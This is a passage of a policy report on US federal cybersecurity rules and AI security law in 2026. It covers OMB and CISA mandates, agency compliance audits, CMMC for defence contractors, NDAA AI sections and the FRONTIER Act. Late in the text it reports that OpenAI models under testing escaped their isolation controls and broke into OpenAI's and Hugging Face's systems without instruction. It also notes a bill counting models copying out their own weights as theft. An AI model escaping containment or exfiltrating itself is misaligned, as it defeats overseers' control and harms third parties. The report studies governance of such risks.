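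Using a common form helped because agencies often cannot inspect commercial software, and one agency has little influence over a large supplier. The form let them all make the same request. It also made someone at the company responsible for the answer, since a false statement to the government can be a crime.

In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Vought gave the administration's reasons for ending the secure software development mandate. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Contractors also had complaints, and *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the attestation had created some uncertainty.

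Vought's description of the requirement as "unproven" is fair, since it covered all the affected software for only about 16 months and OMB published no comparison showing that it prevented break-ins. But Vought offers no evidence that requirements written by each agency will work better. OMB also could have addressed hardware by adding a hardware form, without abolishing the software form.

The complaint about paperwork applies most strongly to attestations that nobody checks. Biden's January 2025 order would have had CISA check some of them. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in industry took the cancellation of the procurement rule as a sign that the new administration disliked the attestation form. The government dropped the planned checks, which might have made attestations more reliable, and later dropped the attestations too.

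M-26-05 still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of hardware and software and to write policies that match their risks. It also allows them to keep using the form or to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. Suppliers could face different questions from each agency, which would bring back some of the burden that Vought wanted to remove.

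NIST did not withdraw SP 800-218, and Vought lists it as a reference that agencies can use. Its legal effect changed because OMB required agencies to ask about it and later dropped that requirement. SP 800-218A, the companion on generative AI, lost its most obvious route to becoming mandatory, though a future OMB could restore it with another memorandum.

### CISA's binding directives

FISMA also gives CISA's binding operational directives their legal force. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult NIST's director about any directive that implements NIST guidance. The Secretary can also issue separate emergency directives in response to a serious threat.

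The newest major example is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, from 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) explains that AI may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and an attack on systems that lack it. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies have between 3 and 60 days to fix a flaw, and can leave the least urgent until a scheduled upgrade. The deadline depends on four facts:

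- whether outsiders can reach the system;
- whether CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers already use;
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack;
- whether success would give the attacker partial or total control.

The directive would apply to a flaw in the program that runs a language model, but it is less useful when the weakness is in the model's weights. If a model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents, there may be no patch to install, and the agency can only restrict the model or wait for the developer to retrain it. The directive tells agencies to review whether their contracts need changes, but it does not bind contractors directly.

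Agencies do not always comply with binding directives. In December 2024, CISA ordered agencies to apply secure settings to their cloud software by June 2025. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and that 78 still had not fully complied by February 2026. The missing settings included basic ones, such as requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in.

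The inspector general for Homeland Security concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time. The statute requires agency heads to comply, but they face no consequence if they don't. OMB can restrict an agency's technology funds, but doing so may leave an agency with weak security less able to improve it.

Directives can still change what agencies do. CISA reported in 2023 that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more at civilian agencies had fallen by about 70%, even though, as SecurityWeek notes, the directive behind that list did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. The better result may be partly because repairing a known flaw is a clear task that CISA can check by scanning a network.

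### How far agencies comply

Each year, every agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from management, evaluates the agency's security programme. OMB's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets the questions they all use. Inspectors general rate each programme on a five-level maturity scale, and it normally has to reach the fourth level, "managed and measurable", to count as effective.

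The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has reviewed these ratings. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports that inspectors general rated 18 of 23 large agencies' programmes "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Newer GAO reviews cover particular requirements. *Cybersecurity* (November 2026) examined plans for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside. *Internet of Things* (2026) checked whether agencies kept lists of connected devices, from building controls to hospital equipment.

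| Requirement | Date | Agencies that met it in full |
|---|---|---|
| An effective security programme | 2022 | 8 of 23 |
| CISA's cloud settings | February 2026 | 24 of 102 |
| OMB and NIST guidance on zero trust plans | August 2026 | 5 of 22 |
| OMB's rules on device inventories | September 2026 | 7 of 22 |

These counts do not distinguish between an agency that missed one item and an agency that ignored the whole requirement. For example, 15 of the 22 agencies had set up a device inventory, but only seven met all of OMB's rules. The results are still a poor foundation for M-26-05, which depends on agencies knowing what hardware and software they have.

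Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and money. OMB is also partly at fault, because by September 2026 it had not issued updated guidance on device inventories for the fiscal year ending that month. GAO warned that this left agencies without a clear reason to prioritize the work.

Agencies' results for fiscal 2025 vary widely. The Environmental Protection Agency reached the fourth level overall and on 19 of 25 measures, according to its inspector general. The Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas, FedScoop reported, but earned the top rating for incident response. Its inspector general's *Report 26-10* (2026) made 17 new recommendations, which the agency's managers agreed to act on.

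Some agencies dispute audit findings. Auditors made 19 recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which did not concur, according to Executive Gov. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports that the department said the audit did not fully reflect the current state of its security. That is plausible, since the audit covered fiscal 2025 and appeared in July 2026, but many of the outstanding recommendations concerned faults that earlier audits had also found. *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's chief information officer made a similar complaint in October.

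This record matters for AI because the planned overlays build on the moderate baseline. If an agency has not secured its staff accounts, better controls on a model will provide limited protection, since an intruder with a stolen account can read the same letters the model reads.

### Has compliance meant fewer breaches?

The public figures do not show a clear link between agencies' security ratings and the number of incidents. In fiscal 2019, the number of agencies that OMB rated as "managing risk" rose from 62 to 72, according to Executive Gov, and reported incidents fell by 8%, according to Security Magazine's *White House Says Fewer Cybersecurity Incidents Affected Federal Networks in 2019* (2020). Inspectors general's ratings also improved between 2021 and 2022. But incidents then rose 9.9%, from 29,319 in fiscal 2022 to 32,211 in fiscal 2023, according to *OMB details increase in agency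 cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024).

Incident totals are a poor measure of security. They count employees' violations of acceptable-use rules as well as foreign spying, and an agency that improves its logging will discover incidents it used to miss. Major incidents are harder to overlook, and they rose from three in fiscal 2019 to 11 in fiscal 2023. Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024) lists the Health, Treasury and Justice departments among the 2023 victims. The increase may not mean that security got worse, because the numbers are small and attackers may have become more active.

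Inspectors could learn more from a narrower comparison between the 24 agencies that had applied all of CISA's required cloud settings by February 2026 and the 78 that had not. They could count how often intruders took over cloud accounts in each group, before and after the deadline, and adjust for the number of accounts. This would test specific safeguards against the attacks they are supposed to stop, although the groups would still differ in size and in how much they interest foreign spies.

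## How guidance becomes binding on government contractors

A contract can require a private company to follow a named document, whereas CISA's directives and OMB's memoranda bind agencies. If the company doesn't comply, the government can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, has used contracts this way for ordinary computer security for more than a decade. Congress has now told it to do the same for AI.

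### SP 800-171 and the defence contract clause

NIST published SP 800-171 in June 2015. It sets requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information that companies hold on their own computers. This is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. NIST started from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and removed whatever applied only to federal agencies or had little to do with confidentiality. The second revision, from 2020, has 110 requirements.

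The Pentagon made SP 800-171 compulsory within two months. In August 2015 it issued an interim rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and put the document into clause 252.204-7012 of its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Contractors objected that they needed time, so in December the Pentagon gave them until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties on to certain subcontractors.

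For several years hardly anyone checked whether contractors met the security requirements. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of fewer than a dozen contractors, not chosen at random. The auditors tested the companies' systems against the requirements and found weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and known flaws that nobody had repaired. The contracting offices had not verified compliance before awarding the work. The sample was too small to show how common these failures were, but it did show that signing the contract clause was weak evidence of compliance.

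From November 2020, contractors had to give the Pentagon a score for their compliance with security requirements. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and so had an interest in finding low scores.

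A company's own score can be far from the truth. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but a consultant it hired later calculated the score as −142. The company left the old figure in the government's database for nearly a year after that, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the resulting court case.

### The certification scheme

According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were doing what they had promised. It has three levels. At Level 1, companies assess their own basic safeguards for routine contract information. At Level 2, either the company or an accredited outside assessor checks compliance with the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 further requirements meant to protect against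 skilled attackers.

In 2021 the Pentagon suspended the first version of CMMC in favour of a simpler "CMMC 2.0". PubKGroup reported that the new version was supposed to cut costs and required outside certification for only some companies at Level 2. CMMC 2.0 took four years to reach contracts.

| Date | Step | Who checks the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | Nobody |
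| August 2015 | The Pentagon puts it into a contract clause | The contractor |
| End of 2017 | Deadline for meeting the requirements | The contractor |
| November 2020 | Contractors must report a score | The contractor, with some government checks |
| October 2024 | The Pentagon publishes the CMMC programme rule | No change yet |
| 10 November 2025 | Phase 1 begins | The contractor, whose senior official affirms the result each year |
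| 10 November 2026 | Planned start of Phase 2, now suspended | An accredited outside assessor |
| 10 November 2027 | Planned start of Phase 3, now suspended | Government assessors, for Level 3 |

NIST's guidance became binding on contractors in two months, but the scheme for checking compliance took more than ten years to reach its first phase. Routine outside assessment would have started after more than 11 years if the Pentagon had kept to its plan.

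### Why the Pentagon stopped

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase 2, which was four months away, and every later milestone. Contracting officers must also remove Phase 2 and Phase 3 terms from existing contracts, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026). The original clause and SP 800-171 remain in force, and the Pentagon says it will enforce them through self-assessments, which are still required, and "select government-led assessments".

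The Pentagon suspended the CMMC Phase 2 third-party audit requirements mainly because of cost. In a memorandum quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026), the Pentagon called the scheme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for all small businesses. WilmerHale also reports a severe shortage of assessors.

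In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated about $105,000 for a small firm's Level 2 assessment. It excluded the cost of the safeguards themselves because contractors had been required to have them since 2017. Part of the gap between the two estimates may arise because they cover different costs. If a firm has to spend several hundred thousand dollars to prepare for an assessment, some of that money is probably going to safeguards it had already promised. That is a real burden for a small machine shop, but it comes from the firm's earlier commitment rather than from the assessment itself.

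The Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditation body, defends it as a market-based alternative to bureaucracy but agrees that it could drop duplicated paperwork. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in the scheme's survival, as does Redspin, a company that carries out assessments. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* covers Redspin's annual survey, in which most of the contractors that responded were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, and few had changed their security budgets. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than the rest.

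A task force reviewing CMMC had 60 days to recommend reforms. Its members came from several Pentagon offices, the SBA and the White House, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The Pentagon also asked companies how to make better use of "self-attestation capabilities", as the SBA Office of Advocacy noted. More self-attestation would be cheaper, but it also allowed MORSECORP to report a score of 104. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

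### What Congress ordered for AI

Seven months before the suspension, Congress told the Pentagon to extend this system to AI. The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, became law on 18 December 2025 and has two sections on the security of AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) deals with the Pentagon's own conduct. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on protecting the AI it uses. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. A report to Congress, due by 31 August 2026, had to cover the gaps in current practice, including the risks from staff using unauthorised AI software.

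*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then make contractors follow it. The section began in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill, according to *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025). The table sets out its main terms.

| Question | What section 1513 provides | What it leaves open |
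|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Insiders, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and accidental exposure | How to test for any of them |
| Which technology? | AI systems the Pentagon acquires, with their weights, source code, training data and methods | Whether a developer's unreleased next model counts |
| Which suppliers? | Anyone with a Pentagon contract "or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host such AI | Suppliers' own subcontractors |
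| How strict? | In proportion to the risk, with a top tier similar to national security systems | Which models belong in the top tier |
| How does it bind? | An amendment to the DFARS "or other similar action", building on CMMC where feasible | Who checks compliance |
| By when? | A status report within 180 days, and a timetable inside the framework | The date of the framework and of the contract rule |

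The biggest change from CMMC is that section 1513 covers model weights. SP 800-171 protects the government's information, and a developer's weights normally belong to the developer. An AI company could score 110 out of 110 and still keep its weights on a poorly guarded server, as long as the server held no government information. SP 800-171 also focuses on confidentiality, so it does little against someone who poisons training data. Section 1513 covers data poisoning as well.

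Two gaps could matter a good deal. First, the definition covers only companies that make an agreement with the Pentagon. Unless the new rule passes the duty down, as the 2015 clause does, it would not reach a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer but has no Pentagon agreement of its own. Nor would it reach a data-labelling firm like the ones whose workers misused access to Anthropic's models. Second, a developer's most valuable weights are often those of a model it has not yet released, which the Pentagon cannot have "acquired".

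The section also requires the Pentagon to consider the rules' costs and benefits for the department, national security and American technological leadership. In particular, it must weigh slower AI development against reduced security risks. The law gives no method for comparing a month's delay with a lower chance of theft, so the result will depend heavily on who makes the comparison.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth favors speed over caution. In his 9 January memorandum on AI strategy, he declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". They suggest that Congress may have to press hard for a proper analysis. The memorandum is only indirect evidence, because it is about adopting AI and does not mention this test, but the suspension of CMMC six months later also suggests a preference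 for speed.

### What has appeared since June 2026

The policy and the status report were both due on 16 June 2026. No policy, framework or status report under these sections appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may still have met its deadlines, since the law requires it to send the reports to congressional committees, not to publish them. It is equally unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the August report on time. But companies cannot prepare for requirements they have not seen, and section 1513 directs the Pentagon to seek industry's help in writing them.

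A framework would not bind anyone by itself. Changes to the purchasing rules can take two to four years or longer after a defence act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Counting from December 2025, that would put a final rule between late 2027 and late 2029, or later. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC also began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act, and that many contractors were still unprepared when it arrived. The firm expects the AI rules to shape commercial practice beyond defence because the Pentagon buys so much.

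The same act also requires the Pentagon to remove some cybersecurity rules while it adds AI requirements. Section 866 told it to standardise its cybersecurity requirements by 1 June 2026, reduce the number of rules specific to single contracts and send new ones through central approval, according to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*.

### Two Senate bills on reporting stolen weights

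Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has backed two bills that would require AI contractors to report security incidents. They are easy to confuse because their main deadlines are the same. One is S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which dates from 2 June. The other is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which she proposed with Senator Jim Banks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) covered that bill on 8 October.

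| | S. 4656 | Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Suppliers of frontier models that the Defense Secretary designates | AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions |
| Theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovery | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Serious flaws or worrying model behaviour | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
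| Regular disclosure | None in the reporting section | Security practices and who has access to weights, certified at least every 90 days |
| Route into force | A clause in new contracts after 30 days and in existing ones within 90 | Regulations within 180 days |
| Other contents | Limits on military uses of AI | Voluntary security guidance |

S. 4656 defines theft to include attempts and cases in which a model tries to copy out its own weights. A contractor would have to report incidents affecting any model it has developed, whether or not the Pentagon uses it. This would close the gap that section 1513 leaves for unreleased models. The Pentagon would pass each report to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify Congress within seven days.

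When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer with good monitoring will have more incidents to report, while one with poor logs can comply by noticing nothing. The reporting section of S. 4656 sets no minimum for monitoring. The October bill partly addresses this weakness by requiring companies to describe their safeguards every few months, so a company with few safeguards would have to disclose that. A false certification could also be a crime, as with the old software attestation form.

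The $100 million threshold would spare small firms the kind of costs that sank CMMC's second phase. It might also exempt a young company with a powerful model and a modest contract. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers worth up to $200 million each, and the regulations would need to specify whether the threshold applies to that ceiling or only to the money spent.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

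The easiest way for such proposals to become law is through the next annual defence act. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks says he worked on a provision for the bill that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats. A milder proposed House amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have required the Pentagon to issue voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180 days and assess the risks within a year.

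A House subcommittee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The contents list of the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* includes both this programme and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

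None of this is law yet. On 8 December the House and the Senate each released a new version of the bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that the two versions still differ. The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), did not have a bill number. Its section 234 would set up a pilot programme for AI systems, using automated tools. Tools of this kind typically find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can reach it. The pilot would help the Pentagon learn which tools work, but it would not specify how a developer should guard its model weights.

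### Civilian contracts

Civilian agencies are further behind. In January 2025 the government proposed a rule that would require contractors across the government to protect controlled unclassified information. The rule is also based on SP 800-171, which defence contractors were already supposed to follow. JD Supra's *What a Year! Cybersecurity Recap and 2026 Forecast for Government Contractors* gives its case number as 2017-016. Officials opened the case in 2017, about eight years before they proposed the rule. Like CMMC, the rule would protect the government's information but not the supplier's model.

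The General Services Administration tried a more direct approach in March 2026, when it proposed a clause on the "basic safeguarding" of AI systems. The draft would have barred suppliers from using government data to train their models and required them to provide American AI. A developer could meet both requirements and still have its model weights stolen.

### Does the CMMC precedent carry over?

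Assessing AI developers should be easier in some respects. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need outside cybersecurity certification at Level 2, and there were too few assessors for them. Only eight companies signed its May 2026 agreements for AI on classified networks, so a government team that spent six weeks on each could examine them all in a year. The largest developers spend billions on computers and could easily afford a $600,000 assessment that might drive a machine shop out of defence work.

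Delay is a more serious objection. Strong isolation slows research, and a developer may care more about losing a month than about paying an assessor. The top tier of section 1513 would require protection like that of national security systems, and developers will probably argue most about which models belong in that tier.

These companies are in a strong position to fight. The Pentagon has few alternatives because few companies make frontier models, and several of the eight signatories mainly sell chips or cloud services. The choice is narrower still because Section 1532 of the same act bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Defence work is also a small part of these companies' business.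 An agreement worth up to $200 million is about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the department has more leverage than those figures imply. The two fell out in early 2026 over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models. Vincent reports that the May agreements left Anthropic out, and that the eight companies agreed to provide AI "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon was willing to lose a leading supplier over a contract term, and competitors took the work. It has not yet shown the same determination about security, and it would run out of suppliers if it did this many times.

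Rapid changes in AI are a problem for the details of a rule more than for the duty it imposes. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, and a contract rule can take longer to write than a model stays in use. SP 800-171 shows how fixed requirements become outdated. NIST issued a third revision in May 2024, but the Pentagon told contractors to stay with the second, from 2020, because CMMC was built around it. Contractors were still following the second revision in late 2026.

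A better clause would contain only duties that are likely to last, such as protecting model weights, reporting theft within 72 hours and letting government assessors in. The specific safeguards would go in a separate document that the Pentagon could revise, and changes would apply to a contract only when it came up for renewal. Suppliers would know the rules for the length of each contract, and the government would not need a new regulation for every new attack. NIST's planned overlay for AI developers would suit this purpose if it were finished.

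The Pentagon has so few suppliers that it would not have to wait for the regulation either. The words "other similar action" in section 1513 seem to allow it to negotiate the same terms with each company, and it has already gotten eight companies to sign at once. But contract terms bind only companies that have contracts. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements, and excluding a developer reduces its influence over how that developer protects its model weights.

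## Proposals to bind AI developers by law

A statute could apply to every company that trains a frontier model, including companies that the Pentagon has excluded or that never sought its contracts. Three federal proposals from 2026 would use that power very differently. The mildest, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would write NIST's testing centre into law. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety plans and submit to outside checks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline rather than a bill, would treat dangerous models much as the government treats nuclear material.

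| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act | Safety and Security Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | NIST, after consulting developers | Developers, within minimum requirements from a new Commerce Department official | NIST, the Energy laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies |
| Who checks | The NIST centre, if the developer agrees | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Federal examiners inside the companies |
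| What follows a failure | No penalty | Fines, and in an emergency an order to stop | Civil liability and penalties, set out only for defence AI |
| Progress | House Science Committee approved it in June | Introduced in the House in July | Published in November |

None of the three proposals was law in early December. The two bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

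### A NIST centre with a legal basis but no powers

In 2025 the Commerce Secretary reorganised and renamed CAISI, and a later secretary could close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it by law for five years as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test models, support NIST's voluntary guidelines and improve security measures against serialization attacks, tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks.

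None of the seven items on the bill's list plainly covers an intruder who uses a stolen password to copy a model's weights. In NIST's taxonomy, model extraction means reconstructing a model by querying it. But the list is not exhaustive, and the bill mentions data-centre and hardware security elsewhere, so the centre could still work on weight theft.

Developers would take part by voluntary agreement. The bill denies the centre's director any power to make or enforce rules, and it bars every federal, state, local and tribal government from using what a developer shares with the centre to regulate a related activity. The bar is meant to encourage candour, but a developer that expected trouble over a flaw could report it to the centre and then argue that regulators may not act on it. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats contains a similar bar but lets agencies use the information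 when they develop security regulations, an exception Congress could copy.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap of 15 on experts the centre could hire outside the normal pay scales. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

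### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte was also working on a bill that would impose legal duties. In early June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft also covered CAISI, shared computing for researchers, frontier model safety and AI's effects on jobs, and proposed auditing how developers secure their model weights.

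A bill that broad gives many legislators something to oppose. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model provisions separately as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The six are split evenly between Republicans and Democrats. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the change, calls the result "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with strong means of enforcement.

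The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developer. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, measured over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register |
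| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a licensed verifier |

A large developer's framework would have to cover the security of its weights. The yearly auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The bill's effectiveness therefore depends on the minimum requirements, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write. NIST's overlay for developers would be an obvious source for these requirements, but it is only an outline.

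Every frontier developer would have to report theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident, even if no one was harmed. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent billions, so it would have to report a theft but would not have to publish a plan for preventing one.

A developer that broke any of these duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. For a violation that lasted a year, the maximum fine would be $365 million, or about 11% of the average of $3.3 billion a year that the smallest developer in the top tier spends on AI. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in.

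The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, much more than for breaking the bill's other duties, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

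No other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would therefore have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of its models off the market. But officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

The FRONTIER Act was awaiting a committee session in late August. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted that session in September and new language on containing models. He was responding to an escape at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls isolating them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's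 research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The bill as introduced would require OpenAI to report such an escape.

Senators were negotiating their own bill. They considered a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for a law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her plan would have federal agencies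 do some of the testing themselves.

### Who would verify the largest developers?

The FRONTIER Act would leave that testing largely to independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The Under Secretary would license these private bodies to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough. An IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

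"Good enough" is hard to define. An IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a chance well enough to tell 1% from 6%, and the developer is the most likely source of the benefits figure. The test also allows large benefits to a company's customers to offset a danger to people who never use the model.

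*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, raises a similar objection to a federal plan that OpenAI published. The plan relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and the critique warns that developing them will take years. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for the rules on licensing IVOs. California faces the same shortage. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the state wants mandatory AI audits while its lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

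The government already uses accredited private laboratories to test encryption products against a FIPS. NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and issue certificates, though vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for one. The scheme works as well as it does because the laboratories have an exact specification to test against. IVOs could check encryption, access lists and caps on outgoing data in much the same way, so they could start with the security of weights while researchers work on harder questions.

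The other worry is that an IVO might not be independent, because the developer would hire it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had others spot-check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

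Random assignment would achieve less with only a handful of AI developers and perhaps as few IVOs. But the Commerce Department could still collect the fees and pay the IVOs, so that an IVO would not fear losing its client if it reported problems. The bill's summary mentions no such arrangement. The bill relies instead on the licensing rules, a ban on misrepresentation and a yearly GAO report on whether the IVOs are independent.

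### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have federal agencies, rather than companies, define levels of hazard and match each with safeguards. The agencies would have six months to do this, and the levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The document, which names no author, bases this system on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

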